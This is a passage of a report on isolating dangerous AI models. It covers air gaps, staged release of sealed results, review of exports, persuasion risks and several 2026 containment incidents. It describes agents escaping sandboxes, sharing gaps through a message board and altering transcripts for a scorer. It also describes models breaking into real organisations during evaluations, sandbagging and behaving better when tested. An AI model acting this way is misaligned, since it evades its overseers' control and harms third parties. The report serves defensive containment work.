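Physical disconnection is the strongest barrier against a remote attacker because it removes the network devices and their flaws. But it depends almost entirely on people keeping the networks apart. Someone trying to get around a technical problem can join two networks with a cable in a minute, and may forget to remove it.

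A reasonable design for a dangerous model uses hardware or disconnection for the outer boundary, which rarely needs to change, and software for the inner boundaries, which change with every task. An agent that finds a flaw in the software is still contained by the outer boundary, which no software flaw can open.

### Why AI clusters are hard to wall off

Training a large model splits the work across thousands of accelerators, specialised chips that do most of the computation. These chips exchange data constantly, so engineers can't isolate machines working on the same job from one another and must put the barrier around all of them. The chips are also a weak point. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that graphics processors, the most common kind of accelerator, had very complex firmware, shared memory with the host computer and lacked the protections that ordinary processors have. Chip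 makers have added protections since then, but a laboratory still has to trust firmware that it usually can't inspect.

Accelerators are expensive, so laboratories run one job after another on the same machines. Every change of job requires a reset. If a dangerous model shares a cluster with routine work, the barrier has to allow for whatever the routine work needs.

OpenAI's connection settings varied by dataset and by job, and each exception had a sensible reason, such as a task that involved browsing. But an approved connection can be used in ways nobody approved. On 26 May, agents with permission to read the web through a controlled service used it to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. This was separate from the July attack.

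OpenAI's anonymous security engineer said that thousands of researchers also build and alter the company's training environments. According to OpenAI's technical report, security gaps often come from human error, from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from someone not realising that a change affects security. Even very careful staff will open a gap eventually. If they make 1,000 changes a week and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of creating a way out, the chance of at least one gap is about 1% in a week but about 40% in a year.

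The gap then only has to go unnoticed until an agent finds it, which may not take long with tens of thousands of agents at work. In July the message board made this worse, because an agent that found a gap could immediately share it with all the others.

OpenAI disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) that two outside testers' configurations had also let its models act beyond the intended boundary.

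A smaller, separate cluster for dangerous models would avoid much of this. Fewer people would change it, every job on it could use one of a handful of fixed configurations, and nobody's routine work would need an exception. OpenAI already does part of this by requiring its strictest safeguards for jobs that involve Astra or cybersecurity. A dedicated cluster would waste some capacity whenever it had no work, and researchers would complain about the fixed configurations. Those complaints are useful because staff who can't do their jobs with what the cluster provides are likely to find a way around it.

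### What governments and power plants already do

In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 into an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The system runs on a network that only the US government can access. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, which suggests that the boundary encloses a large network as well as a data centre.

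The model in this system is static. It can read the files analysts give it but doesn't learn from them, so one analyst's secrets can't end up in the weights and appear in a later answer to somebody else. This closes one channel for data to pass between runs. The agencies still had to test and accredit the system after it went live.

Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, did something similar with a whole supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes an agreement to work with Microsoft to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on a machine called Venado. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3. The machine has 2,560 chips that each combine an ordinary processor with an accelerator, and researchers at three national laboratories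 share it. Moving the whole machine behind the boundary keeps classified and open work from sharing hardware.

Companies can buy a smaller version of this. Google, for example, sells a form of its cloud that runs on a customer's premises without an internet connection and can include its Gemini models. A bank or hospital that uses such a system gets much of the protection against outsiders, as long as its own staff control what goes in and out.

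Even with these measures, an isolated network is still vulnerable. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, notes that classified nuclear weapons systems on air-gapped networks can still suffer cyberattacks. It also points to less restricted places nearby, such as training pipelines and data preparation areas. An attacker who can't get into the isolated network may be able to tamper with something that staff later carry into it.

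Nuclear power plants have used one-way transfer devices for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance describes nested security levels, with data flowing only outward from the levels that contain the most important control systems. Engineers in an office can read a reactor's temperature, but neither they nor anyone on the internet can use that link to send the reactor a command.

The plant's designers leave the outward direction open because they assume that the equipment inside is trustworthy and the threat is outside. Copying this arrangement would not address the worry that an AI system will act on the world, because the AI could do so through the outward link.

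Protecting weights is more like containment, because both try to limit what leaves. RAND, a research organisation, defined five levels of security in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The highest is meant to resist the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's proposed measures against such attackers include completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, and special hardware that lets people use a model but not copy it. RAND didn't expect companies to reach this level quickly or without government help.

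A network that met RAND's highest level would be a good starting point for containing an AI, but it is designed to protect the weights from people, including spies on the staff. It isn't designed for a running model that looks for flaws in the network. Going by their public descriptions, the same is true of the Microsoft and Los Alamos systems. They are meant to let people with security clearances talk freely to a model, so a model that tried to manipulate people would have thousands of potential targets.

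The rules such places apply to their employees are easier to transfer. A classified site gives staff access only to what their work requires, requires two people for some actions, and keeps records that the person being monitored can't alter. A laboratory can treat a running model like an employee it hasn't yet cleared. The July agents had more freedom than a classified site would give a new employee, because they could leave messages in a shared store without logging in and no monitor was reading their reasoning.

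## Open a sealed system in stages

A laboratory can seal a system without knowing anything about it, because the same locked room can hold either a harmless model or a dangerous one. To open the room, staff must judge what comes out. At the first opening, they have no information from the run to base that judgement on, because reading any of it already opens a channel.

A person who has read a misleading report can't unread it, either. A mistake in opening the system is also easy to miss. Good monitoring raises an alarm when a model breaks through a barrier, but a harmful result that staff have approved looks useful until somebody acts on it.

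The laboratory can still keep each opening small and write the rules before the run starts, when nobody is behind schedule or curious about the answer.

### A procedure for the first opening

Defence and intelligence agencies have long moved data between systems with different security levels. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recently updated its framework for doing this, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The steps below are an untested proposal for adapting that kind of practice to a sealed AI.

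1. Halt the run at the agreed time. Pause all computation but leave the power on, because some of the evidence is in memory and disappears when the machine switches off.
2. Preserve the state. Copy the memory, disks and logs to storage inside the boundary, and compute a fingerprint of each copy, a short number that changes if anything in the file does. Nobody reads the copies yet. They include the weights, so they need the same protection.
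3. Export the least informative result that answers the question staff wrote down before the run. A simple scoring program that the AI can't alter should produce this result.
4. Inspect the export on separate equipment, such as a basic computer with no network connection that displays plain text and never runs anything from the file. Babcock and colleagues also suggested in 2017 adding noise to outputs to destroy hidden messages.
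5. Have two people approve the export, each reaching a decision before they discuss it.
6. Reset the hardware before anyone decides what to do next, so that nobody skips the reset in a hurry to continue.
7. Decide whether to reseal the system or move it one mode down. If the next question is of the same kind, another sealed run will usually do.

Suppose staff are testing whether a model can find flaws in 40 programs. Whether it found flaws in more than ten is one bit of information. The number of programs in which it found flaws, from 0 to 40, is about 5.4 bits, and a list of which ones is 40 bits. The model's own explanations could fill many pages and contain almost anything. Staff should export the single bit first. Because they have preserved the state, they can retrieve the count or the list later without running the model again, so the main drawback of a small first export is delay.

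Two approvals are more than some governments require. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), written for government computers, require one trustworthy source to review, authorise and digitally sign data before it leaves a secret or top secret system. Staff then validate the signature, search the text for keywords and quarantine anything that fails these checks. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), requires a strictly limited list of people who may approve a release.

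These rules are mainly meant to catch secrets and the people who smuggle them out. With a sealed AI, the document itself may also influence its reviewer. A second approver helps guard against this, and against an employee who wants to release the AI for ideological reasons, a risk that Babcock and colleagues raised. But two approvers can fail together, just as two barrier layers that share a password can, because people who read the same persuasive text may well make the same mistake.

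Giving the two people different jobs makes their decisions more independent. One can read the result and decide whether to approve it. The other can then confirm, without seeing the content, that the result has the agreed length and format and that its fingerprint matches the file the first person approved.

### What a restricted answer is worth

A sealed system releases so little that it is reasonable to ask why anyone would run it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous.

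The argument for accepting the remaining danger is that even a very short answer can be valuable. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidate materials works, and each takes a week to test. Testing them in random order takes about 500 weeks on average. An oracle can name one candidate in about 10 bits. If it is right half the time, the average falls to about 250 weeks, and a wrong answer wastes only one week. As with Yampolskiy's safe questions, the engineers rely on their own test to determine whether the answer is right.

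A restricted answer is much less useful when no such test exists. "This drug is safe for 20 years of use" is also a one-bit answer, but checking it independently could take 20 years. A fixed set of answers also prevents the system from reporting a discovery nobody asked about, such as a flaw that all 1,000 candidates share.

### The evidence each step down needs

Some work can't be done in sealed runs, however well the laboratory chooses its questions. For that work, the laboratory should move down one mode at a time and ask for evidence about the channels each move opens.

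| Move | What it allows | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the first sealed result | Staff learn a few bits | The export can't carry more than the agreed amount, and staff have vetted every possible message |
| Sealed to air-gapped | People talk to the model | Sealed tests of its hacking and persuasion skills, and a record made outside the sandbox that shows no tampering |
| Air-gapped to offline environment | The host machines may have network links | A red team at least as capable as the model couldn't get out, and staff have stopped a run in a drill |
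| Offline environment to filtered network | The model reaches some real services | The model ignored or reported fake ways out, and no listed service can pass its traffic elsewhere |
| Filtered network to open use | The model meets anyone's tools and data | Safeguards work with no barrier around the model, and it behaves much the same whether or not it has reason to suspect a test |

Babcock and colleagues proposed the fake ways out and suggested putting tripwires on them. Persuasion is the hardest of these skills to test while the system is sealed, because the model has no real people to persuade. A laboratory can have it argue with another model, but that is weak evidence of how well it would persuade people, so the first live conversations should be brief, with short replies.

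Evidence about one version of a model doesn't automatically cover the next. After more training, or with new tools or much longer runs, the system should return to the strictest mode for which the old evidence no longer applies. The laboratory should decide beforehand which results would return a system to a stricter mode. Otherwise, staff who want to continue will be tempted to count an ambiguous result as a pass.

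### Patches, data and tools carried in

A system isolated for months also needs things from outside. *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes how operators of isolated industrial networks use portable media to bring in firmware updates and take out log data. If they use one memory stick for both jobs, it becomes a two-way channel.

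To import a patch carefully, staff first download it on a connected machine outside the boundary. They check its digital signature, which shows who issued it, and its fingerprint, which shows whether it has changed since. They then scan it for malicious code and active content, meaning anything in the file that can run. The Australian Signals Directorate requires these scans, and requires staff to quarantine any file that fails until someone has reviewed it. Staff then copy the patch to a disc, carry it in, check the fingerprint again and install it on a spare machine before using it anywhere important.

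A write-once disc is the best choice, because the machine inside can't add anything to it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026) strongly encourage write-once media for transfers between systems in different security domains. The previous edition (2025) tells staff to sanitise rewritable media after every transfer, erasing the data so that nobody can recover it. Flash memory that has held secret data keeps its classification even after sanitising. A laboratory that follows the same rule would not take a memory stick back out once it had been inside, because memory sticks contain flash memory. For larger volumes, a one-way transfer device pointing inward avoids the problem.

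A valid signature shows where a patch came from, but the patch may still be harmful. An attacker who has broken into the software maker may be able to sign anything. Waiting two weeks to install a patch gives other customers time to discover problems with it, but leaves the original flaw open to an AI that may be looking for it. Which risk is greater depends on the patch. A fix for the sandbox should usually go in quickly, while a new version of a plotting tool can wait.

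Ordinary import checks look for files that could damage a machine or spread malicious code. When the sealed system contains an AI, staff also have to consider what it could learn from a file. Babcock and colleagues list material that could help an AI plan an attack: personal information about the researchers, books on psychology or negotiation, and manuals for the AI's own hardware and software. They suggest a content filter as a light measure, though the researcher would still have to decide what to share.

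The notes that come with a security patch often describe the flaw it repairs, so staff should keep them outside at least until every machine inside has the patch. For a sealed system, staff should collect all imports and load them between runs, after the reset.

### Who reads 1.5 million words a day?

In air-gapped use, people can ask for as much text as they like, but someone has to review whatever leaves the boundary. Suppose an agent writes 1.5 million words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day can read 90,000 of them.

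1,500,000 ÷ 90,000 ≈ 16.7, so about 17 people

That is a normal speed for reading easy prose, but far too fast for checking code for hidden flaws. Covering weekends raises the staff to 24, and having two people read everything raises it to 47. A thousand such agents would need nearly 17,000 readers a day.

The most obvious remedy is to let less out. If the agent writes a 500-word summary each day, one person can check it in a few minutes, and the rest of the record can stay inside. But people then see only one word for every 3,000 in the record, and the agent chooses what they see, so it can hide a mistake by leaving it out. Random checks of the full record help find common faults but usually miss rare ones. If staff read a random 5% of the record, they have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 bad passages, but a 5% chance if there is only one.

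A fixed format limits what the agent can include. For each program it tests, it might record whether it found a flaw and rate the severity from 1 to 5. Software can reject anything that doesn't fit, and the format leaves hardly any room for persuasion. But it also leaves out the explanation an engineer needs to repair the flaw.

Automated review keeps the full text and has another model read it first. Suppose a day's output is 5,000 passages of 300 words each, five of them dangerous, and the reviewing model catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags about 54 passages, which one person can read in a little over an hour, but it misses one dangerous passage every two days on average.

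The 90% figure may also be far too high for an agent that tries to fool the reviewing model. METR said the AI agents that read its transcripts were often unreliable. The text under review can also contain planted instructions, so the reviewing model should run inside the boundary and be able to output only a flag. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to raise too many false alarms, "to disastrous effect."

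The Australian rules allow either a person or an approved system to authorise the export of secret data. Letting a program do this is more reasonable when it looks for classification markings than when it has to recognise manipulation. For a dangerous model, a sensible arrangement is to use fixed formats wherever the question allows and have people read any free text that leaves, with automated review as an extra check. This limits free text to what the available people can read, which will frustrate anyone who hoped to use the model as an ordinary assistant.

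### Can reviewers trust their own judgement?

For years, the best-known evidence on whether an AI could persuade people to let it out came from Yudkowsky's informal box experiments, in which a person played the AI. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published much larger experiments on how well AI models persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four studies covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team preregistered all four, publishing its plans before collecting data.

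In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and the AI models beat them by a further 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, the AI's lead was 4.1 points, down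 from 6.0 in a comparison within the first study.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were accurate.

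The fourth study tested whether AI could also change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

It is unclear how far these results apply to trained operators. The participants were paid online volunteers with no duty to resist and no warning that their partner might be an AI. Changing someone's opinion by 13 points out of 100, or getting them to donate a few pence, is also much easier than getting a security officer to break a rule. The coaching taught people to persuade, so it doesn't show whether operators can be trained to resist persuasion. Babcock and colleagues expected a small group of operators to be easier to protect because a laboratory could screen and train them carefully, but noted that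 these operators might face "extremely clever trickery."

Knowing more about an issue did little to protect people from the AI's advantage over human persuaders, which was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but this wouldn't help an operator who approves an export the same afternoon they are persuaded.

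A laboratory can apply the finding about length and speed right away by limiting the AI to short, slow replies and leaving a night between reading a result and approving anything that depends on it. The AI could still do harm, because even with short, slow replies it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by 9.7 points. A sealed run is more restrictive, since the AI can't respond to its reader at all, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations, so their results don't show how persuasive a single written document would be.

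### The trained model is an output too

A laboratory that trains a model in isolation and then deploys it releases far more information than any report contains, and nobody can read the model's weights the way a reviewer reads a report.

A released model keeps whatever it learned in training. If training rewarded it for getting around a filter, it may try something similar on a customer's network. It may also have learned how the sandbox works, which matters if the customer uses the same software. Ordinary tests may not reveal such habits, because a model can behave normally until a particular situation triggers them.

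The safest option is to leave the weights inside and export only vetted answers, but then few people can use the model. A laboratory could also use vetted answers to train a new model outside. Reading ten thousand examples of 200 words each would take one person about 22 days. The new model would probably be less capable than the original and might still pick up unwanted habits from text that looked harmless to the reviewer.

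Most companies will want to use the model they trained. They should treat it as untested, even if the training run went smoothly, and start evaluating it under seal. Running the same tests on a copy saved before the isolated training helps show what the training may have changed, but only in behaviour that somebody thought to test.

If the company keeps the model's weights on its own servers and customers send requests, it can still withdraw the model after discovering a problem. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, because anyone can keep a copy.

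### Does good behaviour in isolation carry over?

Tests in isolation predict how a model will behave in open use only if it acts much the same way in both settings. The incidents of 2026 give reasons to doubt that it will. One Anthropic model stopped after realising its target was real, and some OpenAI agents altered transcripts for a scorer they wrongly thought would read them. In both cases, the models seem to have acted on what they believed about their setting.

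In the Anthropic case, recognising that the situation was real made the model more careful. A model could instead behave well only when it suspects a test. These cases show that a model's beliefs about its setting can affect its behaviour, but they don't show how often models recognise tests or how much their behaviour changes when they do.

Test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises most of the tests. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests it is given. If those tests represent open use, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the model recognised 950 of them and behaved better because of it, only the other 50 are informative, and that upper limit rises to about 6%. The laboratory usually can't tell which 50 they were.

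Isolation can also change behaviour without the model suspecting anything. A sealed test of a single agent could not have shown the kind of cooperation that OpenAI's agents developed through their message board. A model in open use may also have more time and better tools than evaluators gave it.

One partial remedy is to run the same task with and without clues that it is a test, and compare the results. If the model behaves differently, the laboratory knows that its other scores are unreliable. If it doesn't, the clues may have been too weak, or the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

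Laboratories can also rely more on evidence of what a model is unable to do. A model that can't write a working attack won't become able to write one just because nobody is watching. But a model that can write one may deliberately do badly on the test, so evaluators should give a model the extra training that Clymer and colleagues describe before testing it.

After that, the laboratory has to learn from real use. It can open the model to a few users with close monitoring and treat the first weeks as part of the evaluation. This produces realistic evidence that isolated testing can't, but any failure affects real people.

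### Exceptions pile up

Under the default-sealed principle, every opening needs a reason, but people who want to use a system can nearly always find one. Babcock and colleagues worried that a container would work only up to a point, after which a researcher "would break something security-critical to work around a limitation." They thought the most likely causes were incompatible tools and annoying configuration.

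Pressure to open the system grows when it proves useful. If a sealed run produces a promising antibiotic, everyone involved has a reason to want faster access, but the discovery isn't evidence that faster access is safe.

Exceptions that may each be reasonable can add up to a much larger risk. Suppose a laboratory grants one a week, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of giving the AI a way out. After a year there are 52, and if they all stay open, the chance that at least one gives the AI a way out over the following year is about 23%. If each exception expires after a month, only about four are open at any time, and the chance is about 2%.

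AISI had approved open internet access for less capable models, and that access shows how an exception can stay in place after the reason for it no longer applies. The connections OpenAI kept for metrics, logging and authentication show that even an exception with a good practical reason can give agents a way out.

Every exception should therefore have an expiry date and a named owner, and all exceptions should lapse when a more capable model arrives, until someone justifies them again. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging who authorised each transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how. For secret and top secret systems, staff must verify the complete log at least monthly. A laboratory could have the staff who verify the log also review open exceptions, preferably choosing people who don't need any of them for their own work.

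If staff keep renewing the same exception, the laboratory should probably build a narrow permanent channel for it and test that channel properly. If the laboratory refuses the request every month instead, someone is likely to run an unauthorized cable to the system.

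## Check that isolation holds and respond when it fails

An unauthorised cable rarely causes problems that staff would notice. The laboratory's documents still describe an air gap, and people keep making decisions as if it were there. Somebody has to check for such openings, check again after every change, and know what to do if they find one.

### Why testing can't prove that no channel exists

A single message that arrives outside proves that a channel exists, but a test in which nothing arrives shows only that one tester, with particular tools, failed to get through particular routes on a particular day. The claim that no channel exists covers every route, including those nobody has thought of, and it has to stay true after the test ends.

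Flaws can also go unnoticed through years of ordinary use. Gerke, in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, reports on a flaw in Linux, which many cloud servers run. It allowed a program inside a virtual machine to reach the computer hosting it. The flaw dates from 2008, but a researcher found it only in 2026, after a cloud company offered prizes of up to a million dollars in total for breaking out of its sandbox. Anyone who tested an affected machine in those 18 years and found nothing had missed this flaw.

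A mathematical proof can cover every route, but only within the description of the system it assumes. For example, a proof about a sandbox's code doesn't cover the hardware it runs on or a setting that somebody changes later.

It is more practical to replace the broad claim that a system is isolated with smaller claims that people can check. Examples are that only two cables leave the room and both carry only power, that the machines contain no radio, and that a message sent from the sandbox on Tuesday didn't reach a server outside. A simple barrier requires fewer of these claims than a complicated one, which is another reason to build the outer boundary from hardware.

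### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration audit | Wrong settings and unnecessary permissions | Unknown flaws, and changes after the audit |
| Physical inspection | Stray cables, radio devices, forgotten memory sticks | Anything in the software |
| Attempts from inside | Open routes that someone thought to try | Routes nobody thought of |
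| Traffic watched from outside | Real crossings, whatever caused them | Data hidden in approved traffic, and routes that avoid the sensor |
| Red-teaming | Unknown flaws, and combinations of small ones | Flaws the red team can't find or doesn't report |

A configuration audit compares a system's actual settings with the ones the laboratory intended. Auditors should read the actual settings from the running machines, because documents go out of date. The audit takes little effort, and software can repeat it after every change, but it can't find a mistake in the intended settings. OpenAI's package store would have passed in July, because OpenAI had meant it to have an internet connection.

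Physical inspection suits an air gap best, because the main claim to check is about physical objects in a room. An inspector can check one small room in an afternoon. Large data centres are harder. If one has 100,000 cables and an inspector misjudges one in 10,000, the inspection will include ten mistakes, and a single mistake can break the air gap. Inspectors also can't tell what a permitted cable carries by looking at it.

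The simplest test from inside is a short program that tries to contact an outside address, running in the same place and with the same permissions as the AI. The laboratory should own the server at that address and check what arrives there, because a request can get out even if no useful reply comes back. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered in September 2026 that it had misread some of its alerts. When an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, the company had taken this as a sign that the attempt had failed, although requests had already gone to outside services.

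Staff who watch traffic from outside the boundary don't need to guess its route in advance. A sensor on the only outgoing link records whatever crosses it, and the AI can't edit the record. The sensor needs testing too, which staff can do by occasionally sending a harmless marked message through it and checking whether the alarm goes off.

Red-teaming is the only item in the table that seriously searches for unknown flaws, and it costs the most. If a red team finds nothing, the barrier may be strong or the team may be weak, and the report alone doesn't show which.

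### What 300 clean trials are worth

A laboratory that has run many trials without an escape can work out how bad the barrier might still be. Let p be the chance that the barrier fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

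p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

So 300 clean trials are compatible with 100 escapes over the next 10,000 runs. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that.

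The 95% means that a barrier with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 trials at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%.

A trial here is a serious attempt to get out. Most AI runs don't include one, because the agent has a task it can finish and no reason to look at the barrier. If agents try to get out in only one run in 100, 30,000 uneventful runs contain about 300 trials, and the bound is 1% again.

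Any change to the barrier, including a patch made after an escape, also weakens the evidence from earlier trials, because they tested a different barrier. OpenAI had hardened and red-teamed its research environments by August 2026, but a model still escaped in September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

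### Why the runs aren't independent

The formula treats each trial as a fresh roll of the same dice, which is wrong for AI systems in at least two ways.

Runs share settings, so if a template opens a route to the internet by mistake, every run that uses it has that route. A laboratory with 10,000 clean runs on ten templates has tested for this kind of mistake only ten times. With no failures in ten trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of future templates that could be faulty is about 26%.

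A capable system also adapts. Imagine a barrier with 1,000 possible routes, of which one is open. If each run tries one route at random, the chance of finding the open one within 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each run can read notes from earlier runs and skip the routes that failed, success within 1,000 runs is certain. After 300 failures, the chance of success on the next try has risen from one in 1,000 to one in 700. As the risk rises, the operators see a longer clean record and become more confident.

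OpenAI's agents failed to reach the internet through the package store on 8 May 2026, left notes for one another, and got through by 26 May. An agent can also adapt within a single run. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a Claude model needed an account with an outside service. It tried several ways of getting one, failed, then went back and found another that worked.

Reinforcement learning may strengthen whatever got an agent closer to its goal, so the model can be better at finding gaps at the end of a run than it was during the clean trials at the start.

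A laboratory can partly fix this by wiping everything between trials, counting templates instead of runs, and restarting the count for each more capable model. Even then, 3/n is the best case. If the system adapts, a clean record warrants less confidence than the formula implies, and there is no standard correction for calculating how much less.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the clearest public case of evaluations that everyone assumed were isolated but were not. The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a piece of secret information. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the environments.

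A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environments connected to the internet. Both companies believed the environments had no internet access, and Claude's prompt stated that they had none. When Claude came across real systems, it took them for part of the exercise, and in six runs it broke into them.

Four of those runs, all with Claude Opus 4.7, hit the same organisation. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model obtained credentials and a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before concluding that the company was real and stopping.

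No alarm went off during these runs, the earliest of which dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had disclosed its own break-in on 21 July. It began its review on 23 July and informed Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access." Press reports gave this number prominently, and it is easy to mistake for the number of runs that were online. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) also reported it as the number of runs searched. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them had a connection.

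Claude broke into something in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but many of those runs may have had no connection at all. If 600 were connected, one connected run in 100 ended in a break-in, and if 60,000 were, one in 10,000 did. The figures also don't show how often the isolation itself failed. The first count of incidents was too low as well, since Anthropic found a fourth in August among transcripts that the first search had missed.

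This case would have been easy to prevent. A ten-line program trying to reach the internet from inside would have found the connection before the first evaluation started. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A configuration audit might well have missed it, because each company could have audited its own half against its own understanding of the arrangement. A laboratory that uses outside evaluators should therefore make one person responsible for the whole boundary, and that person should test it from where the model will run.

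The laboratory's mistaken belief about the barrier also weakened a second safeguard, the model's own reluctance to attack real companies, so the two failed together. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. The prompt had also told it that it was in a simulation. It is safer to tell a model which systems it may touch than to tell it that nothing it touches is real. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

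Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is plainly right about the cause of the connection, but less convincing about the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which identified the system as real in all four of its runs and continued each time. Anthropic also notes that the newest model behaved best, which is encouraging but based on one run.

Anthropic has promised wider monitoring of evaluation transcripts, better tools for investigating them, and stricter checks on the companies it works with. It also wants to hold evaluation environments to the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

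### OpenAI's alarm of 20 September

In OpenAI's incident two months later, by contrast, the alarm worked but the response failed. The company believed that an agent in a training run had no internet access, but a gap in the network filtering let it connect. The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues and fragments of text, Mediafax reports, and it asked a public chatbot for help. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, it sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France.

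The times below come from Mediafax and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The 45-minute row is calculated from the rule OpenAI had announced in August.

| Time after the agent reached the chatbot | Event |
|---|---|
| About 15 minutes | The monitoring system raised an alert |
| About 18 minutes | A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically |
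| 45 minutes | Latest time for a pause under the August rule, counting from the alert |
| About 2 hours 45 minutes | Somebody stopped the run by hand |

The rule set a 30-minute target for issuing an alert and another for pausing the activity unless staff could show the alarm was false. In September, OpenAI comfortably met the first target but missed the second by about two hours.

That assumes the rule applied. It covers only highest-priority alerts, and Mediafax reports that the monitoring hadn't given all such cases the severity OpenAI expected. Either the 20 September alert had top priority and staff missed the deadline, or it was wrongly given a lower priority and the deadline never applied. In both cases, an agent stayed online for more than two hours after a person had acknowledged the alert.

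It is less clear why nobody acted sooner. The reviewer may have counted on the automatic stop. People often check less carefully when they believe a machine will catch the problem, so a stop that fails silently may be worse than none. OpenAI's staff had also decided against stopping a run in June, and the company later admitted, according to Axios, that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

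### How much a slow stop can cost

Twenty trivial questions to a chatbot did little harm, but the same delay with a different agent could have done a great deal. A link that carries a billion bits a second can move one terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) in about 2 hours 13 minutes, which is less time than the agent had. Stopping the transfer after 45 minutes would still have let about a third of the weights out.

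The design of the barrier should therefore account for response time. If a laboratory might need 2 hours 45 minutes to stop a run and wants to lose no more than 1% of the weights, it has to limit the link to about 8 million bits a second. If it can reliably stop the run within 45 minutes, it can allow nearly 30 million. Limiting the link speed doesn't protect a password, because a password fits in the first packet.

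OpenAI's rule sensibly makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, but somebody still has to pause the run. A better arrangement stops the run automatically when the time is up unless two people have cancelled the stop, so the run halts even if staff are confused, asleep or miss a message. False alarms would interrupt work. Losing three hours to one false alarm a week would take up 3/168, or about 1.8%, of the running time, which a laboratory can probably accept for its most dangerous models.

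The stop also needs unannounced drills on real runs. The 3/n rule applies here as it does to the barrier, so after 30 successful drills the stop could still fail up to one time in ten.

### After the stop

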